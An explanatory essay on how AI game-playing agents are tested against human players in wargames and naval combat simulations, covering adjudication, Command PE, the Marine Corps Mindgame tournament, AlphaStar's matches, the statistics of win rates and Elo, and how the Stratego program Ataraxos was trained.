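# Testing AI decision aids against human players in wargames and simulated naval combat

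## Wargames, combat simulations and the roles AI plays in them

A wargame represents a conflict without real forces, and its players make decisions and face the consequences. Armed forces use wargames to train officers, try out plans and work out what kind of force to build. Many wargames now run on computers, and an AI agent, a program that observes the state of a game and chooses actions in it, can play in them. From December 2026, for example, the US Marine Corps University will let service members fight simulated carrier battles against such an agent. Much of the military interest is in whether similar software could advise officers in real battles. Software that can beat an experienced officer in a simulated battle won't necessarily be a good adviser, because playing a game well, drawing up a good plan and helping another person decide well are separate abilities.

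Wargamers disagree on what counts as a wargame. Black and Darken (2024), of the Naval Postgraduate School in California, collect several definitions. The one in US joint doctrine requires people who make decisions and respond to the results. An older Navy definition, by Frank McHugh, requires only a simulation of selected parts of a conflict under predetermined rules, data and procedures, so it would include a game between two programs, which the doctrinal definition would exclude. Black and Darken lean towards the human-centred view. In their view, wargames do not predict wars but are particularly valuable for understanding how people make decisions in war.

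A combat simulation is a computer model that calculates movement, detection, weapon fire and damage from the orders it receives, and it can run unattended. A digital wargame is a combat simulation with players.

### Adjudication

After a player moves, a person or a computer has to decide what happens, which wargamers call adjudication. Suppose a Blue destroyer fires eight missiles at a Red frigate. Under written rules, an umpire might look up a table, find that each missile has, say, a one-in-four chance of getting past the frigate's defences, and roll dice for each. On average two missiles hit, but about one time in ten all eight fail. A computer would instead simulate each missile's flight, check when the frigate's radar detects it, and work out whether each attempt to shoot it down succeeds. A panel of experts might decide by discussion, without calculation, that the frigate is still afloat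 but its radar is out of action.

Large games mix these methods, which causes problems. *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* (Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk) describes Global 21, a game that the US Naval War College ran for the Pacific Fleet with over 700 participants across nine 20-hour days. In the college's traditional games, players write orders, adjudicators carry them out as competent subordinate commanders would, and experts determine the results of combat before the next turn begins. For Global 21, the college added a set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard to help adjudicate how each side found and tracked some of the other's ships.

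The tools needed far more detail than an admiral's order contains, including exact positions, timing, course, speed and the number of missiles in a salvo. The college therefore appointed a few players as "Battle Watch" officers to make these tactical decisions while the simulation ran. Analysts afterwards had to work out which decisions the commanders had made and which the watch had made. The same problem arises whenever an agent wins a simulated battle, because some of the fighting follows from its plan and some from lower-level behaviour that the plan only triggered.

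### A naval engagement, step by step

Take two carrier groups, Blue and Red, several hundred kilometres apart, neither knowing where the other is.

The engagement begins with a search. Blue's commander decides where to send patrol aircraft and whether the ships should switch on their radars. Radar helps Blue find Red, but Red's receivers can usually pick up the transmissions from further away than the radar can detect Red. Blue doesn't know where Red is or whether Red has already detected Blue.

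The simulation determines whether each sensor detects each object within range, based on factors such as distance, the curve of the earth, weather and the size of the target. It often draws a random number to settle the result. A detection gives Blue a contact, which is a mark on the map whose position is uncertain and becomes more so as the contact ages. The commander decides whether to follow it up. An area with no contacts may still contain a submarine.

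The commander must then identify the contact, which could be Red's carrier, a tanker or a decoy. Sending an aircraft closer would help, but it would take time and put the aircraft at some risk. The commander therefore has to choose between waiting and acting on a probable identity, and a good opponent will try to make that choice harder.

If Blue attacks, the next step is weapon assignment, which means deciding which missiles to fire at which targets, how many to fire, from which ships, and when. Missiles fired now cannot be used later, and Blue cannot see how many interceptors Red has left. The target also moves during the missile's flight. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 20 minutes to cover 300 kilometres, and a ship making 30 knots moves about 18 kilometres in that time.

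The defender has much less time to act. A radar 20 metres above the water detects a missile flying at a height of 5 metres only when it comes within about 28 kilometres. At 300 metres a second, the missile covers that distance in roughly 90 seconds. Red's commander therefore makes most of the important choices beforehand, such as which ship guards which direction, how many interceptors to fire at each incoming missile and how much to leave to automatic systems. Red still cannot tell whether a second wave is behind the first.

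Last, the simulation works out which missiles hit, which systems fail, and whether the ship burns or sinks. Red gets a fairly full report of its own losses, but Blue may see only that a contact has slowed down or disappeared. Blue must then decide whether to fire more missiles at a ship that might already be out of action.

Wargames and combat simulations involve imperfect information, meaning that players cannot see everything that matters, such as the enemy's position or identity. This is also true of poker, but not of chess. The simulation holds the true position of every ship, and whoever connects an agent to it decides how much of that information the agent receives. An agent with access to the true positions would be playing a much easier game than the officer playing against it.

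### Command Professional Edition

Much of what follows concerns Command Professional Edition, or Command PE, the professional version of a commercial computer game about modern air and naval combat. The Marine Corps Gazette's *Wargaming with Command Professional Edition* (2021), written by staff of the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, describes a customer's experience with it. The laboratory had been using the software since January 2020 to test proposals for the future Marine Corps, and had adapted part of the software's database of ships, sensors and weapons for use at the secret classification level. According to Black and Darken, China's People's Liberation Army trains officers on a system called Mozi, whose developers imitated an earlier version of Command and also intended it as a place to create and train AI agents.

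In the laboratory's games, Blue and Red teams drew up plans and a trained operator typed them into the software. The battle then ran in accelerated time while the players watched a shared map and called out changes. In big scenarios the operator had to keep pausing the clock, so the laboratory paid for a multiplayer version in which several teams could enter orders at once. The software logs every action and its effects, which makes it attractive for comparing players.

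Command PE is designed for battles of about 12 to 48 hours, not campaigns. It does not automatically resupply airfields with fuel and ammunition, and the 2021 version simulated ground combat poorly. Because it is a commercial product, users also cannot fully inspect the algorithms that determine hits. I think this last limit matters most for evaluating AI, because an agent may win because of a quirk in rules that the evaluators cannot read.

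Unlike a human player, an AI agent needs a simulation that runs faster than real time. Black (2024), in *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, scored agents over 100,000 games each in Atlatl, a simulation played on a game board. At real-time speed, 100,000 twelve-hour naval battles would take about 137 years. Matrix Games claims in a publisher's notice, *Command Professional Edition at I/ITSEC* (2021), that its software manages thousands of entities faster than real time, but gives no figure for the speed.

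The other is control from outside. Instead of a mouse and a screen, an agent needs a connection through which it can read the situation and send orders. Matrix Games lists such a network connection among the features of the standard edition of *Command Professional Edition*, along with a mode that runs repeated battles without a display.

Faster models are usually less detailed. Compton and colleagues found that more sophisticated models needed more processing time and human attention, and they warn that if a model takes an hour to run, designers may start building the game's turns around it. Developers of agents face a similar temptation to pick scenarios that run quickly.

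### Opponent, substitute, analyst, adviser

The traditional computer player is a scripted opponent, which follows rules written in advance and does not learn or plan. A learned agent learns how to play from experience, usually a very large number of practice games. A language model is trained on large amounts of text and replies in text, so it can summarise a game or propose a plan.

American official documents from late 2026 refer to AI as "Super Intelligence", or "SI", because President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI. The label is therefore not evidence that a system outperforms people. Compton and colleagues follow this usage and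 write "SI tools" for language models and similar software.

AI can do at least four jobs in a wargame, the most visible of which is playing the opponent. A good opponent is hard to beat, or at least teaches the loser something. MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* describes a Marine Corps tournament in which an agent from the company Strategy Robot plays the enemy inside Command PE and adjusts its tactics as the battle develops.

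A substitute player fills a role for which no suitable person is available, such as an allied commander or the subordinates whose parts the adjudicators played in Newport. Strong play can be a drawback in a substitute. For example, a program that plays brilliantly is a bad substitute for a cautious admiral with poor intelligence about the enemy, and the right test is whether it behaves as that admiral would.

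Software used as an adjudicator or analyst helps decide a game's outcomes or interpret them afterwards, but does not play. Analysts at Global 21 fed game data into MAGE, a system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, kept its findings separate from those of the human analysts, and then compared the two sets. They judged that such tools were improving but could not yet handle the complexity of wargame data, and had difficulty identifying which player decisions had mattered. The Marine Corps tournament also has software in this role, a language model with which players can discuss the records of their finished games. The tournament will therefore include two quite different AI systems, an opponent and a reviewer, and a high score for the opponent will not be evidence that the reviewer is good.

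The adviser role matters most to commanders. A decision aid gives them an assessment, a warning or a recommended action, but leaves the decision to them. Piedfort (2021) reports that a team at a US Navy laboratory in San Diego started with an agent that could find winning moves, then asked how it could help commanders make better tactical decisions. The team rightly treated this as a separate research question, because an AI opponent acts on its own choices, while an adviser's recommendations go to a person who may misunderstand them, distrust them or follow them too readily. Testing an adviser therefore requires comparing people's decisions with and without it. Black and Darken, who are enthusiastic about the technology, concede that winning games is "just the first step" towards showing that an AI can offer useful insight to planners and commanders.

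### Two kinds of naval decision aid

At sea, "adviser" can mean an aid that ranks threats and assigns weapons within seconds, or one that drafts courses of action (candidate plans for achieving a mission) over minutes or hours.

Threat-ranking aids are used during the 90-second defence step, and warships have carried similar software for decades. The software compares the expected losses from different ways of assigning interceptors. Suppose two missiles are approaching, one towards a carrier that the commander values at 10 and one towards an escort valued at 4. Three interceptors are ready, each with a 70 per cent chance of stopping the missile it is aimed at, and any missile that gets through destroys its target. Assigning two interceptors to the carrier's missile and one to the escort's gives an expected loss of 10 × 0.3² + 4 × 0.3 = 2.1. Reversing the assignment gives 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3²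 = 3.36, and using all three to protect the carrier gives 4.27. A computer can do this for dozens of missiles faster than an officer can read the screen. The result depends on how accurate the ship values and interception probability are, and it assumes that both contacts are missiles. The commander has little time to do more than approve or veto the recommendation.

A planning aid might propose that the carrier group approach from the north with its radars off, or that it hold back and send submarines ahead. The commander has time to question the proposal, change it or ask for another. Checking it is harder, because no calculation settles which plan is better and the result depends on what the enemy does. Black and Darken complain that today's analysis of courses of action concentrates on friendly plans and pays very little attention to how an adversary might react. They hope that agents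 with goals of their own will come up with enemy moves that experienced planners would never think to list. This seems to me the most attractive argument for planning aids, but finding such moves is different from achieving a high win rate, since a move can be well worth a planner's attention even if it usually loses.

A simulated carrier battle involves both planning and missile allocation. An agent could win through a clever plan or superb missile allocation, even if the other was ordinary. Black separated the two in one of his agents, using a learned component for high-level decisions and scripts for lower-level tasks. When one program does everything, the final score doesn't show which skill earned the win, or therefore which kind of aid the program might become.

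## What "human level" means and how a match measures it

An agent plays at human level when it does at least as well as a human baseline, meaning the scores that particular people got under particular conditions. A claim of human level is incomplete without details of the people the agent faced, the conditions, the scenarios and the score.

"It plays naval combat at human level" could describe an agent that beat three lieutenants who had never used the software. A fuller claim might be that an agent won 58 per cent of 200 games on four carrier scenarios against officers with at least 100 hours in the simulation, with the same sensor data and the same clock for both sides. Although the second claim sounds less impressive, another team could check it, and a navy could judge whether those officers resemble its own.

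### The Mindgame Tournament

The Marine Corps University announced its Humans vs. Machine Mindgame Tournament on 14 October 2026 and scheduled it to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. One of its two scenarios sets two carrier groups against each other, and the other involves a drone swarm. No results seem to have come out by 4 December 2026, three days after the scheduled start.

The opponent comes from Strategy Robot, a company founded by Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University. According to Mönch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme*, Sandholm wanted to apply the technology behind his poker program Libratus to wargames, and a Pentagon innovation office gave the company a $10 million contract to study the idea for military simulations. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament*, quotes the Marine Corps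 message that invited players to apply, which describes the agent as "a highly trained adversary" that will anticipate what players do. The message is a recruiting notice and doesn't include a win rate, which the tournament should produce.

MeriTalk sets out the rules. Active and reserve service members, defence civilians, contractors and allied personnel could apply until 14 November. The university gives preference to people who have used Command PE or its consumer version, Command: Modern Operations, but beginners could also apply. It planned tutorials and practice sessions before the start. Players may fight the agent repeatedly, as long as software licences are available. To enter the final standings, a player must complete at least five games in each scenario. The university averages the player's five highest scores in each scenario and combines the two averages.

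These rules make sense for a competition among people who all face the same agent, but they are less suited to measuring the agent against people.

### Choosing the people

In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI company, tested its AlphaStar agent on the European servers of StarCraft II, a fast commercial war game in which each player sees only part of what the other is doing. AlphaStar finished in the top 0.15 per cent of about 90,000 players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that Jon Dodge of Oregon State University had not expected AI to become essentially superhuman at the game so soon, while Dave Churchill of Memorial University of Newfoundland thought AlphaStar was not even close to playing like a world champion. They could both be right, since the top 0.15 per cent is 135 players, and the best of them are much stronger than the rest.

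Choosing human players is harder for naval combat, because the best players of the software may not be the best officers. Mindgame's preference for experienced applicants addresses a common weakness of such tests, which is that people lose because they struggle with the menus rather than because the opponent plays better. But it selects for skill with Command PE, which people can have without experience of command at sea. In 2025 Major Matthew Evers, a logistics officer, took third place in the individual category of the Commandant's Cup, a Marine Corps wargaming tournament between human players. In DVIDS's *III MSB Marine Brings Home Wargaming Award* he describes wargaming as "finding a deeper understanding of why the model is presented" as it is. His account suggests that part of what a strong wargamer has learned is how the simulation works. An agent that has practised in the same simulation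 has learned that too, so a match between them tests knowledge of the simulation as well as knowledge of naval combat.

The entrants are also volunteers, chosen partly for their interest. If the agent beat 70 per cent of them, it would probably beat more than 70 per cent of all officers given the same tutorials, but how many more would be unknown. Each entrant competes alone, whereas a real carrier group has a staff and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory's games used whole teams. One person who has to search, identify contacts and allocate missiles from a single keyboard is a weaker baseline than a staff.

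Some published human baselines rest on much less evidence than the one Mindgame will provide. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes how the US Army's research laboratory adapted StarCraft II to represent a brigade attacking across a dry riverbed. The team trained an agent in 8,000 battles against the game's built-in computer player, then tested it in 100 more. The human baseline was one player of unstated skill, who fought ten battles against the same computer player and none against the agent.

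The agent had also been trained to maximise the score used in that comparison, which gave ten points for getting Blue across the riverbed or destroying a Red unit and deducted ten for retreating or losing a Blue unit. The body of the paper describes the agent's result as comparable to the human's and slightly better. The introduction and conclusion state that such algorithms can "significantly outperform" human baselines, but ten battles by one person can't support that claim.

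### AlphaStar and equal conditions

Before AlphaStar played on the public servers in 2019, it played an earlier set of matches that drew a lot of criticism. In December 2018, DeepMind tested the agent in its laboratory against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. AlphaStar won ten games and lost one, including a final live game. Every game used the same map, and both sides always played the same faction out of StarCraft's three.

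The first complaint about AlphaStar was its speed. StarCraft rewards fast clicking, so an agent can win fights without planning them better than its opponent. DeepMind's figures, reported in *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, seemed to answer this complaint. AlphaStar averaged 280 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds to act on what it saw. The Conversation's *Robots can outwit us on the virtual battlefield* nevertheless claims that this version had much faster reflexes than any human, which is hard to reconcile with that delay.

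The better objection is that an average action rate hides short bursts. An agent that makes 2,800 actions in a ten-minute game averages 280 a minute. It could issue orders at 1,500 a minute, far beyond any person, for ten seconds of a decisive fight and still have that average if it made about 259 a minute for the rest of the game. Precision also matters, because many of a professional's clicks are repeats or corrections. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* quotes DeepMind conceding that AlphaStar's actions might be more precise than a person's.

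The other complaint was that the early AlphaStar could see more of the map at once than a human player, who sees one screenful and has to move the camera to look elsewhere. One of the project's leaders, posting as OriolVinyals in an online question session, said the team had relaxed the agent's view mostly for computational reasons, since leaving out camera movements made the games shorter for the agent to learn from. For the live game, DeepMind used a version with a restricted view, which lost to MaNa. Rock Paper Shotgun attributes the loss to removing a superhuman advantage, which may be right, but the evidence is a single game.

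DeepMind then changed the conditions. Its *Nature* paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, argues that StarCraft was designed with human limits in mind, so removing them changes the nature of the game. The new AlphaStar had to move a camera, and its peak action rate was substantially lower than that of human players. DeepMind (2019) worked out the limits on its actions with TLO, one of the two professionals the earlier version had beaten. The agent also had to play all three factions.

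For the new games, players on the European servers could agree from July 2019 to a possible match with AlphaStar, but DeepMind hid which account it was using. The concealment nearly failed after 50 games, when some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games and saw recordings of actions that looked extremely difficult for a human to perform. DeepMind then began switching accounts. AlphaStar eventually won 61 of its 90 games against high-ranking players, and DeepMind declared its StarCraft challenge complete. Other researchers kept working on the game, and Goecks and colleagues mention a later agent that reached the same competitive level with about a sixth of the training time.

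Whether secrecy made the test fairer depends on what one wants to know. David Silver, who co-led the project, wanted to see how AlphaStar did against people who were playing normally. The Conversation objects that anonymity also kept opponents from exploiting weaknesses that earlier games had exposed. Churchill suspected that AlphaStar had such weaknesses, particularly against strategies it had not met before. In the Mindgame Tournament, players know what they are fighting, can play again, and can study the records of their games in between. This gives them time to find a trick that works, so a high win rate for the agent in March would be more impressive than the same win rate in December. That assumes Strategy Robot doesn't update the agent in the meantime, a condition that should also be stated.

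In a naval simulation, the equivalent of AlphaStar's clicking speed is the game clock. Speeding up the clock in Command PE spares players hours of empty sea. But at fifteen times normal speed, a person has six seconds instead of 90 between detecting a low-flying missile and being hit by it. An agent connected over a network might still have time to consider every interceptor. Letting the player pause the clock removes much of that difference. The equivalent of the camera is how each side receives contacts. The person has to find them on a map, while the agent may get all of them as a list.

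The time players have to think varies a great deal, even among the Marine Corps's own tournaments. In the qualifying rounds of the Commandant's Cup, players exchange turns online and normally take a day or two over each turn. An officer who does well at that pace might do badly with a clock running, and an agent's record against such officers would also change with the pace.

### Uneven scenarios and mirrored matches

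Few interesting naval scenarios are fair. One side may have more ships or better radars, or the other may start closer to land-based aircraft. If the human always commands Blue and the agent always commands Red, a win for the agent could come from skill or from an advantage the scenario gives Red.

The Commandant's Cup deals with this by using mirrored matches. Under the rules in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Road to the Commandant's Cup Wargaming Tournament* (2026), two people in each qualifying round play two games against each other at the same time, each playing Blue in one and Red in the other. Suppose that player A's skill is worth 6 points more than player B's, and that the scenario gives Blue a 20-point advantage. A should win by 26 as Blue and lose by 14 as Red. The average of +26 and −14 is +6, which is the difference in skill without the scenario's advantage.

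Swapping sides cancels the scenario's advantage only if that advantage is the same whoever holds it. An agent may be excellent at attacking and mediocre at defending, and its average score would hide that difference, which is what a commander most needs to know. Mirroring is also less useful when matches are scored by wins instead of points. If Blue is so strong that it always wins, every mirrored match ends 1–1, however different the players are.

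MeriTalk's account of the Mindgame rules does not mention players switching sides. This hardly affects the leaderboard, because an uneven scenario helps or hurts every entrant alike, but it matters a lot for any claim about the agent. If the carrier scenario favours one side by 20 points and the agent always plays that side, a tied score would mean the human played much better.

A single scenario, even a perfectly balanced one, also doesn't show whether the result would hold in others. AlphaStar's first ten wins came on one map. Players in the Commandant's Cup play four different games, from Napoleonic battles to near-future coastal warfare, and are paired after the first round by their results so far. In the game Traveller, players designed fleets of 100 ships. According to The Conversation, a program called Eurisko won the US championship in 1981, the organisers then overhauled the rules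 to stop computers, and Eurisko won again the next year. The second win is the better evidence, because fleets tuned to the old rules would not have been enough.

The Mindgame Tournament's two scenarios can show whether the agent handles both a carrier battle and a drone swarm. Showing that the agent is good at carrier battles in general would require a range of carrier scenarios, including some the developers had never seen.

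### Scores and the best-five rule

A combat simulation can count almost anything, so someone has to decide what earns points. Suppose a carrier is worth 100 points and an escort 20. One player sinks the enemy carrier but loses three escorts, for a net score of 40. Another sinks two escorts and loses nothing, which also gives a score of 40. If the mission was to keep a strait open for a convoy, these scores don't show who did better. A trained agent may also be unusually good at earning points, since agents are often trained to do exactly that.

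The Mindgame rule of averaging each player's five best scores adds another complication, because a player's average tends to rise with more games even if their skill doesn't change. Suppose a player's skill stays constant and their scores in one scenario vary by luck, following a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. After five games, all five scores count, and the expected average is 50. After ten games, only the best five count. Their expected values are about 65, 60, 57, 54 and 51, so the expected average is about 57. It rises to about 62 after 20 games and 66 after 40.

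A better player, with a true mean of 55, who has time for only the minimum five games would expect to score 55 and, on average, finish behind the weaker player who played ten. Since play depends on the availability of licences, some entrants may not get to choose how many games they play.

Dropping a player's five worst games out of ten raises the average score, and the size of the gain depends partly on how much luck affects the scores. If they varied with a standard deviation of 2, the gain would be only about 1.5 points. Playing style matters too. A risk-taker with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15 would reach about 61, four points ahead of the steadier player with the same mean. The organisers of a training event may well want this, because it lets people try bold plans and learn from the failures without being penalised, but a commander at sea can't discard the five worst battles.

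Real players also learn, and the best-five average mixes that learning with the effect of extra attempts. To support a human-level claim, the university would do better to publish every game in order, with the number each person played. Analysts could then compare the agent with people in their first game and, separately, with the same people after 20 games, which would probably give two rather different human levels.

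### Win rates and Elo ratings

The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of games that the agent wins. It ignores how close the games were, and it depends on how strong the opponents are. A 70 per cent win rate against beginners may reflect less skill than a 40 per cent win rate against champions.

Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, correct for the strength of the opposition. Each player has a number, R, and the difference between two players' numbers gives a prediction. The expected score of player A against player B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is:

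E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

In the Elo system, player A's expected score against an opponent, E, is 0.5 when their ratings are equal. It rises to 0.64 when A leads by 100 points, 0.76 at 200 and 0.91 at 400. After each game, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is A's actual score and K is a constant that sets how fast ratings move. With K at 20, a win over an equal opponent adds 10 points, while a win over someone 400 points weaker adds less than 2.

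Running the formula backwards converts a win rate into a rating difference. AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games, or 68 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of about 130 rating points over the average high-ranking opponent it played.

Elo gives each player a single rating, which assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Strategy games can break this assumption. For example, a fleet that hides its submarines well might beat a fleet that relies on missiles, the missile fleet might beat one that relies on aircraft, and the aircraft fleet might hunt down the submarines. If these results always hold, all three fleets end up with the same rating, which is useless for predicting any particular match. An agent with a high rating may likewise lose regularly to one kind of opponent. Ratings can also be compared only among players who have faced each other or are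 connected through shared opponents, so a score of 2,000 among Marine Corps players can't be compared with a score of 2,000 on a StarCraft server. Neither score measures how much the agent's advice would improve an officer's decisions.

### How much a 5–0 win establishes

In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition between AI agents that flew simulated F-16 fighters. Heron Systems' agent came first among eight entries. It then beat an experienced Air Force pilot, who flew in a virtual-reality simulator, 5–0. Goecks and colleagues interpret the result as showing precise manoeuvring that may surpass human abilities.

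Five wins in five games give only a rough estimate of the agent's strength. If p is the agent's true chance of winning each game, its chance of winning all five is p⁵. The lower end of an exact 95 per cent confidence interval is the value of p at which five straight wins would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. Solving p⁵ = 0.025 gives p = 0.478, so the interval runs from about 48 per cent to 100 per cent. It just includes an even contest, in which the agent would win all five games once in every 32 matches on average. A sixth straight win would have raised the lower end to 54 per cent, and raising it to 90 per cent takes about 35 straight wins.

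The same method applies to AlphaStar, but its 10–1 score should first be split into 10–0 and 0–1, because the version that lost had a different view of the map from the version that won.

| Match | Result | Win rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight agent against one pilot | 5–0 | 100% | 48–100% |
| AlphaStar, wide view, against two professionals | 10–0 | 100% | 69–100% |
| AlphaStar, restricted view, against one professional | 0–1 | 0% | 0–97.5% |
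| AlphaStar, later limits, against high-ranking players | 61–29 | 68% | 57–77% |

The least spectacular result in the table is the most informative. An agent that would win 19 games out of 20 could still have had the single loss with the restricted view.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat every game as independent, and five fights against one pilot are not. If he has a habit that the agent can exploit, it can do so in all five fights, while a pilot without that habit might have made the score 3–2. The interval of 48 to 100 per cent therefore applies only to that pilot on that day, and one match cannot show how much pilots differ. DARPA later moved from simulators to aircraft, and in 2023 AI agents flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

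More games against the same few people do not solve the problem. Libratus, the poker program that Strategy Robot's work descends from, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands, according to Scientific American's *Humans Fold*. Luck affects each hand so much that a poker match needs very many hands. Playing 120,000 is enough to measure the margin over those four players closely, but the sample is still only four people.

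Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective number of games. If each person plays m games, and differences between people account for a share r of the variation in results, the effective number is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. Suppose 40 entrants in the Mindgame Tournament each play the agent ten times, the agent wins 60 per cent, and r is 0.2. The 400 games are then equivalent to about 143 independent games, and the margin of error grows from roughly 5 percentage points to 8. With 200 entrants playing two games each, the margin would be close to 5 points again, but hardly anyone would have had time to discover the agent's weaknesses.

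## How game-playing agents reach expert strength

Whether players can find an agent's weaknesses depends partly on how the agent learned to play. The best-documented recent example is Ataraxos, a program for Stratego, a board wargame in which players can't see what their opponent's pieces are. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built it at four American universities, partly with money from the US Office of Naval Research, and explain how in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025). *Nature* published the work in October 2026.

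In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on the first four rows of their side of a 10-by-10 board, and the players take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players reveal their pieces, and the lower-ranked one usually leaves the board. Capturing the enemy's Flag wins the game. A player can see where every enemy piece is but not what it is, like a commander tracking unidentified contacts on a map.

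The pieces can be arranged in more than 10³³ ways, whereas an opponent in Texas hold'em poker holds one of only 1,326 possible hands. The methods behind the best poker programs need more computation as the number of hidden possibilities grows, which makes them impractical for 10³³ arrangements.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

In chess, a player can choose the best move by looking at the board. When information is hidden, the best move also depends on what the opponent expects, so a good player has to be somewhat unpredictable.

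Suppose Blue must send a convoy by a northern or a southern route, and Red has one submarine, which can cover only one of them. Both sides choose in secret. A convoy that gets through delivers 10 units of supplies by the shorter northern route and 6 by the southern one. An ambushed convoy delivers nothing.

If Blue always goes north, Red will wait there and Blue will deliver nothing. Suppose Blue goes north with probability p. If Red waits in the north, Blue delivers 6 × (1 − p) on average, and if Red waits in the south, Blue delivers 10 × p. Blue can guarantee the most by making these two results equal, which gives p = 3/8 and an average of 3.75 units whatever Red does. By the same reasoning, Red should wait in the north 5/8 of the time. Blue should use the better route less often than the worse one, because a sensible enemy waits on the better route more often.

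These two strategies form an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Exploitability measures how much a strategy loses, compared with equilibrium play, against an opponent who knows its weaknesses:

exploitability(σ) = v − min_τ u(σ, τ)

Here σ is Blue's strategy, τ is any strategy Red might use against it, u is Blue's average result, and v is the highest average Blue can guarantee, 3.75. If Blue tosses a coin, Red's best reply is to wait in the north, and Blue averages 3, so the coin toss has an exploitability of 0.75. The exploitability of always going north is 3.75, and that of the equilibrium strategy is zero.

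An equilibrium strategy does not take full advantage of a weak opponent. If Red always waited in the north out of habit, Blue could deliver 6 units by always going south, but the equilibrium strategy would still average 3.75. An equilibrium strategy is also awkward to use as advice. A program that recommends the southern route may have chosen it at random, with a 5-in-8 chance, so the fate of one convoy is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. A commander who overrules the program whenever the northern route looks better makes the convoys predictable again.

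Bluffing follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose a Blue force advances and Red can't tell whether it consists of warships or decoys. Red loses 2 points if it withdraws. If it stands firm, it loses 6 points against warships and gains 6 against decoys. If Blue advances only with warships, Red should always withdraw, but then Blue could gain 2 points with decoys at no risk. If most advances are decoys, Red should always stand firm. Red's two choices have the same expected score when the share of decoys, f, satisfies −6 × (1 − f) + 6 × f = −2, which gives f = 1/3, so Blue should bluff in one advance out of three. The bluffs also raise Blue's average score from real attacks, because Red will sometimes stand firm against warships and lose 6 points.

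A program can learn to bluff in this way without anyone teaching it about deception. People who played Ataraxos noticed that it used some bluffs less often than humans do, and others that humans consider too risky. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) quotes Gabriele Farina, who worked on Ataraxos, as saying that the program stays calm when its most valuable piece is exposed and doesn't give away its secrets by overcorrecting.

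In small games, researchers can calculate a program's exploitability exactly, meaning how badly it would do against the opponent best able to beat it. Stratego is too large for them to find that opponent, so they rely on strong human players trying to beat the program, which can miss many weaknesses. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, a Go program that could beat the world's best players still had flaws that people could learn to exploit.

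### Self-play

Ataraxos learned by playing against copies of itself, a method called self-play. It started from random play and used no human games. Its neural network, a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, takes in what a player can see, gives each legal move a probability and forecasts the result of the game. After each batch of games, the training program adjusts those numbers to make moves that turned out better than forecast more likely and those that did worse less likely.

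Simple self-play can cycle through the same strategies when information is hidden. In the convoy game, if Blue favours the north, Red learns to wait there. Blue then learns to go south, Red follows, and Blue returns to the north. Each change improves the result against the current opponent, but neither side necessarily gets closer to its equilibrium strategy.

Sokota and colleagues dealt with this by controlling the size of each change to the network together with the strength of regularisation, a penalty that here pulls the network towards random play so that it doesn't settle on one way of playing too soon. They began training with large changes and a strong pull, then reduced both. When they weakened the pull too fast, the network improved quickly at first, but its play lost variety, it had trouble learning more and it often became easy to exploit. When they weakened the pull too slowly,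 the network stayed underdeveloped.

Training used two networks because arranging pieces and moving them are different tasks. The setup network fills the starting squares one at a time, based on the pieces it has already placed. The move network chooses which piece to move and where. The networks depend on each other because the setup network provides the starting positions and both learn from the results of the games. When the researchers replaced the learned setups with random ones in a smaller trial, the agent's improvement leveled off, partly because the move network had learned inaccurate assumptions about its opponents' pieces.

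The researchers also made each round of training about 2.5 times faster by training only on moves whose results differed most from the forecast. The networks played 163 million complete games.

### Estimating the hidden pieces

A third network, the belief network, estimates what the enemy's hidden pieces are. Self-play makes this fairly easy to teach, because the computer running the games stores the identity of every piece on both sides. The researchers trained the network to predict the hidden pieces from the information available to one player.

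The belief network predicts the hidden pieces one by one, taking its earlier predictions into account. Running it repeatedly produces a set of complete arrangements in which the more plausible ones appear more often. This set is more useful than a single best guess. For example, if a naval contact has a 60 per cent chance of being a tanker, 30 per cent a carrier and 10 per cent a decoy, a plan based on the best guess would treat it as a tanker, while a plan tested on 100 samples would face a carrier in about 30 of them.

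However, the network learned from Ataraxos's own games. It therefore estimates what the pieces would be if the enemy played like Ataraxos, but people arrange and move their pieces differently. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, a standard way to stop a network from relying too heavily on narrow patterns. The program's results against people suggest that its estimates were good enough for Stratego, but the problem would be more serious for a navy facing an unfamiliar enemy.

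### Search at decision time

Ataraxos also searches possible continuations before choosing each move. The belief network first samples possible arrangements of the enemy's pieces. For each candidate move, the program makes the move in the sampled positions, has the move network play both sides from there, and averages the network's forecasts for the positions it reaches. In the match described below, it used 1,000 continuations of 40 moves each, counting both sides, and took about 1.26 seconds per move.

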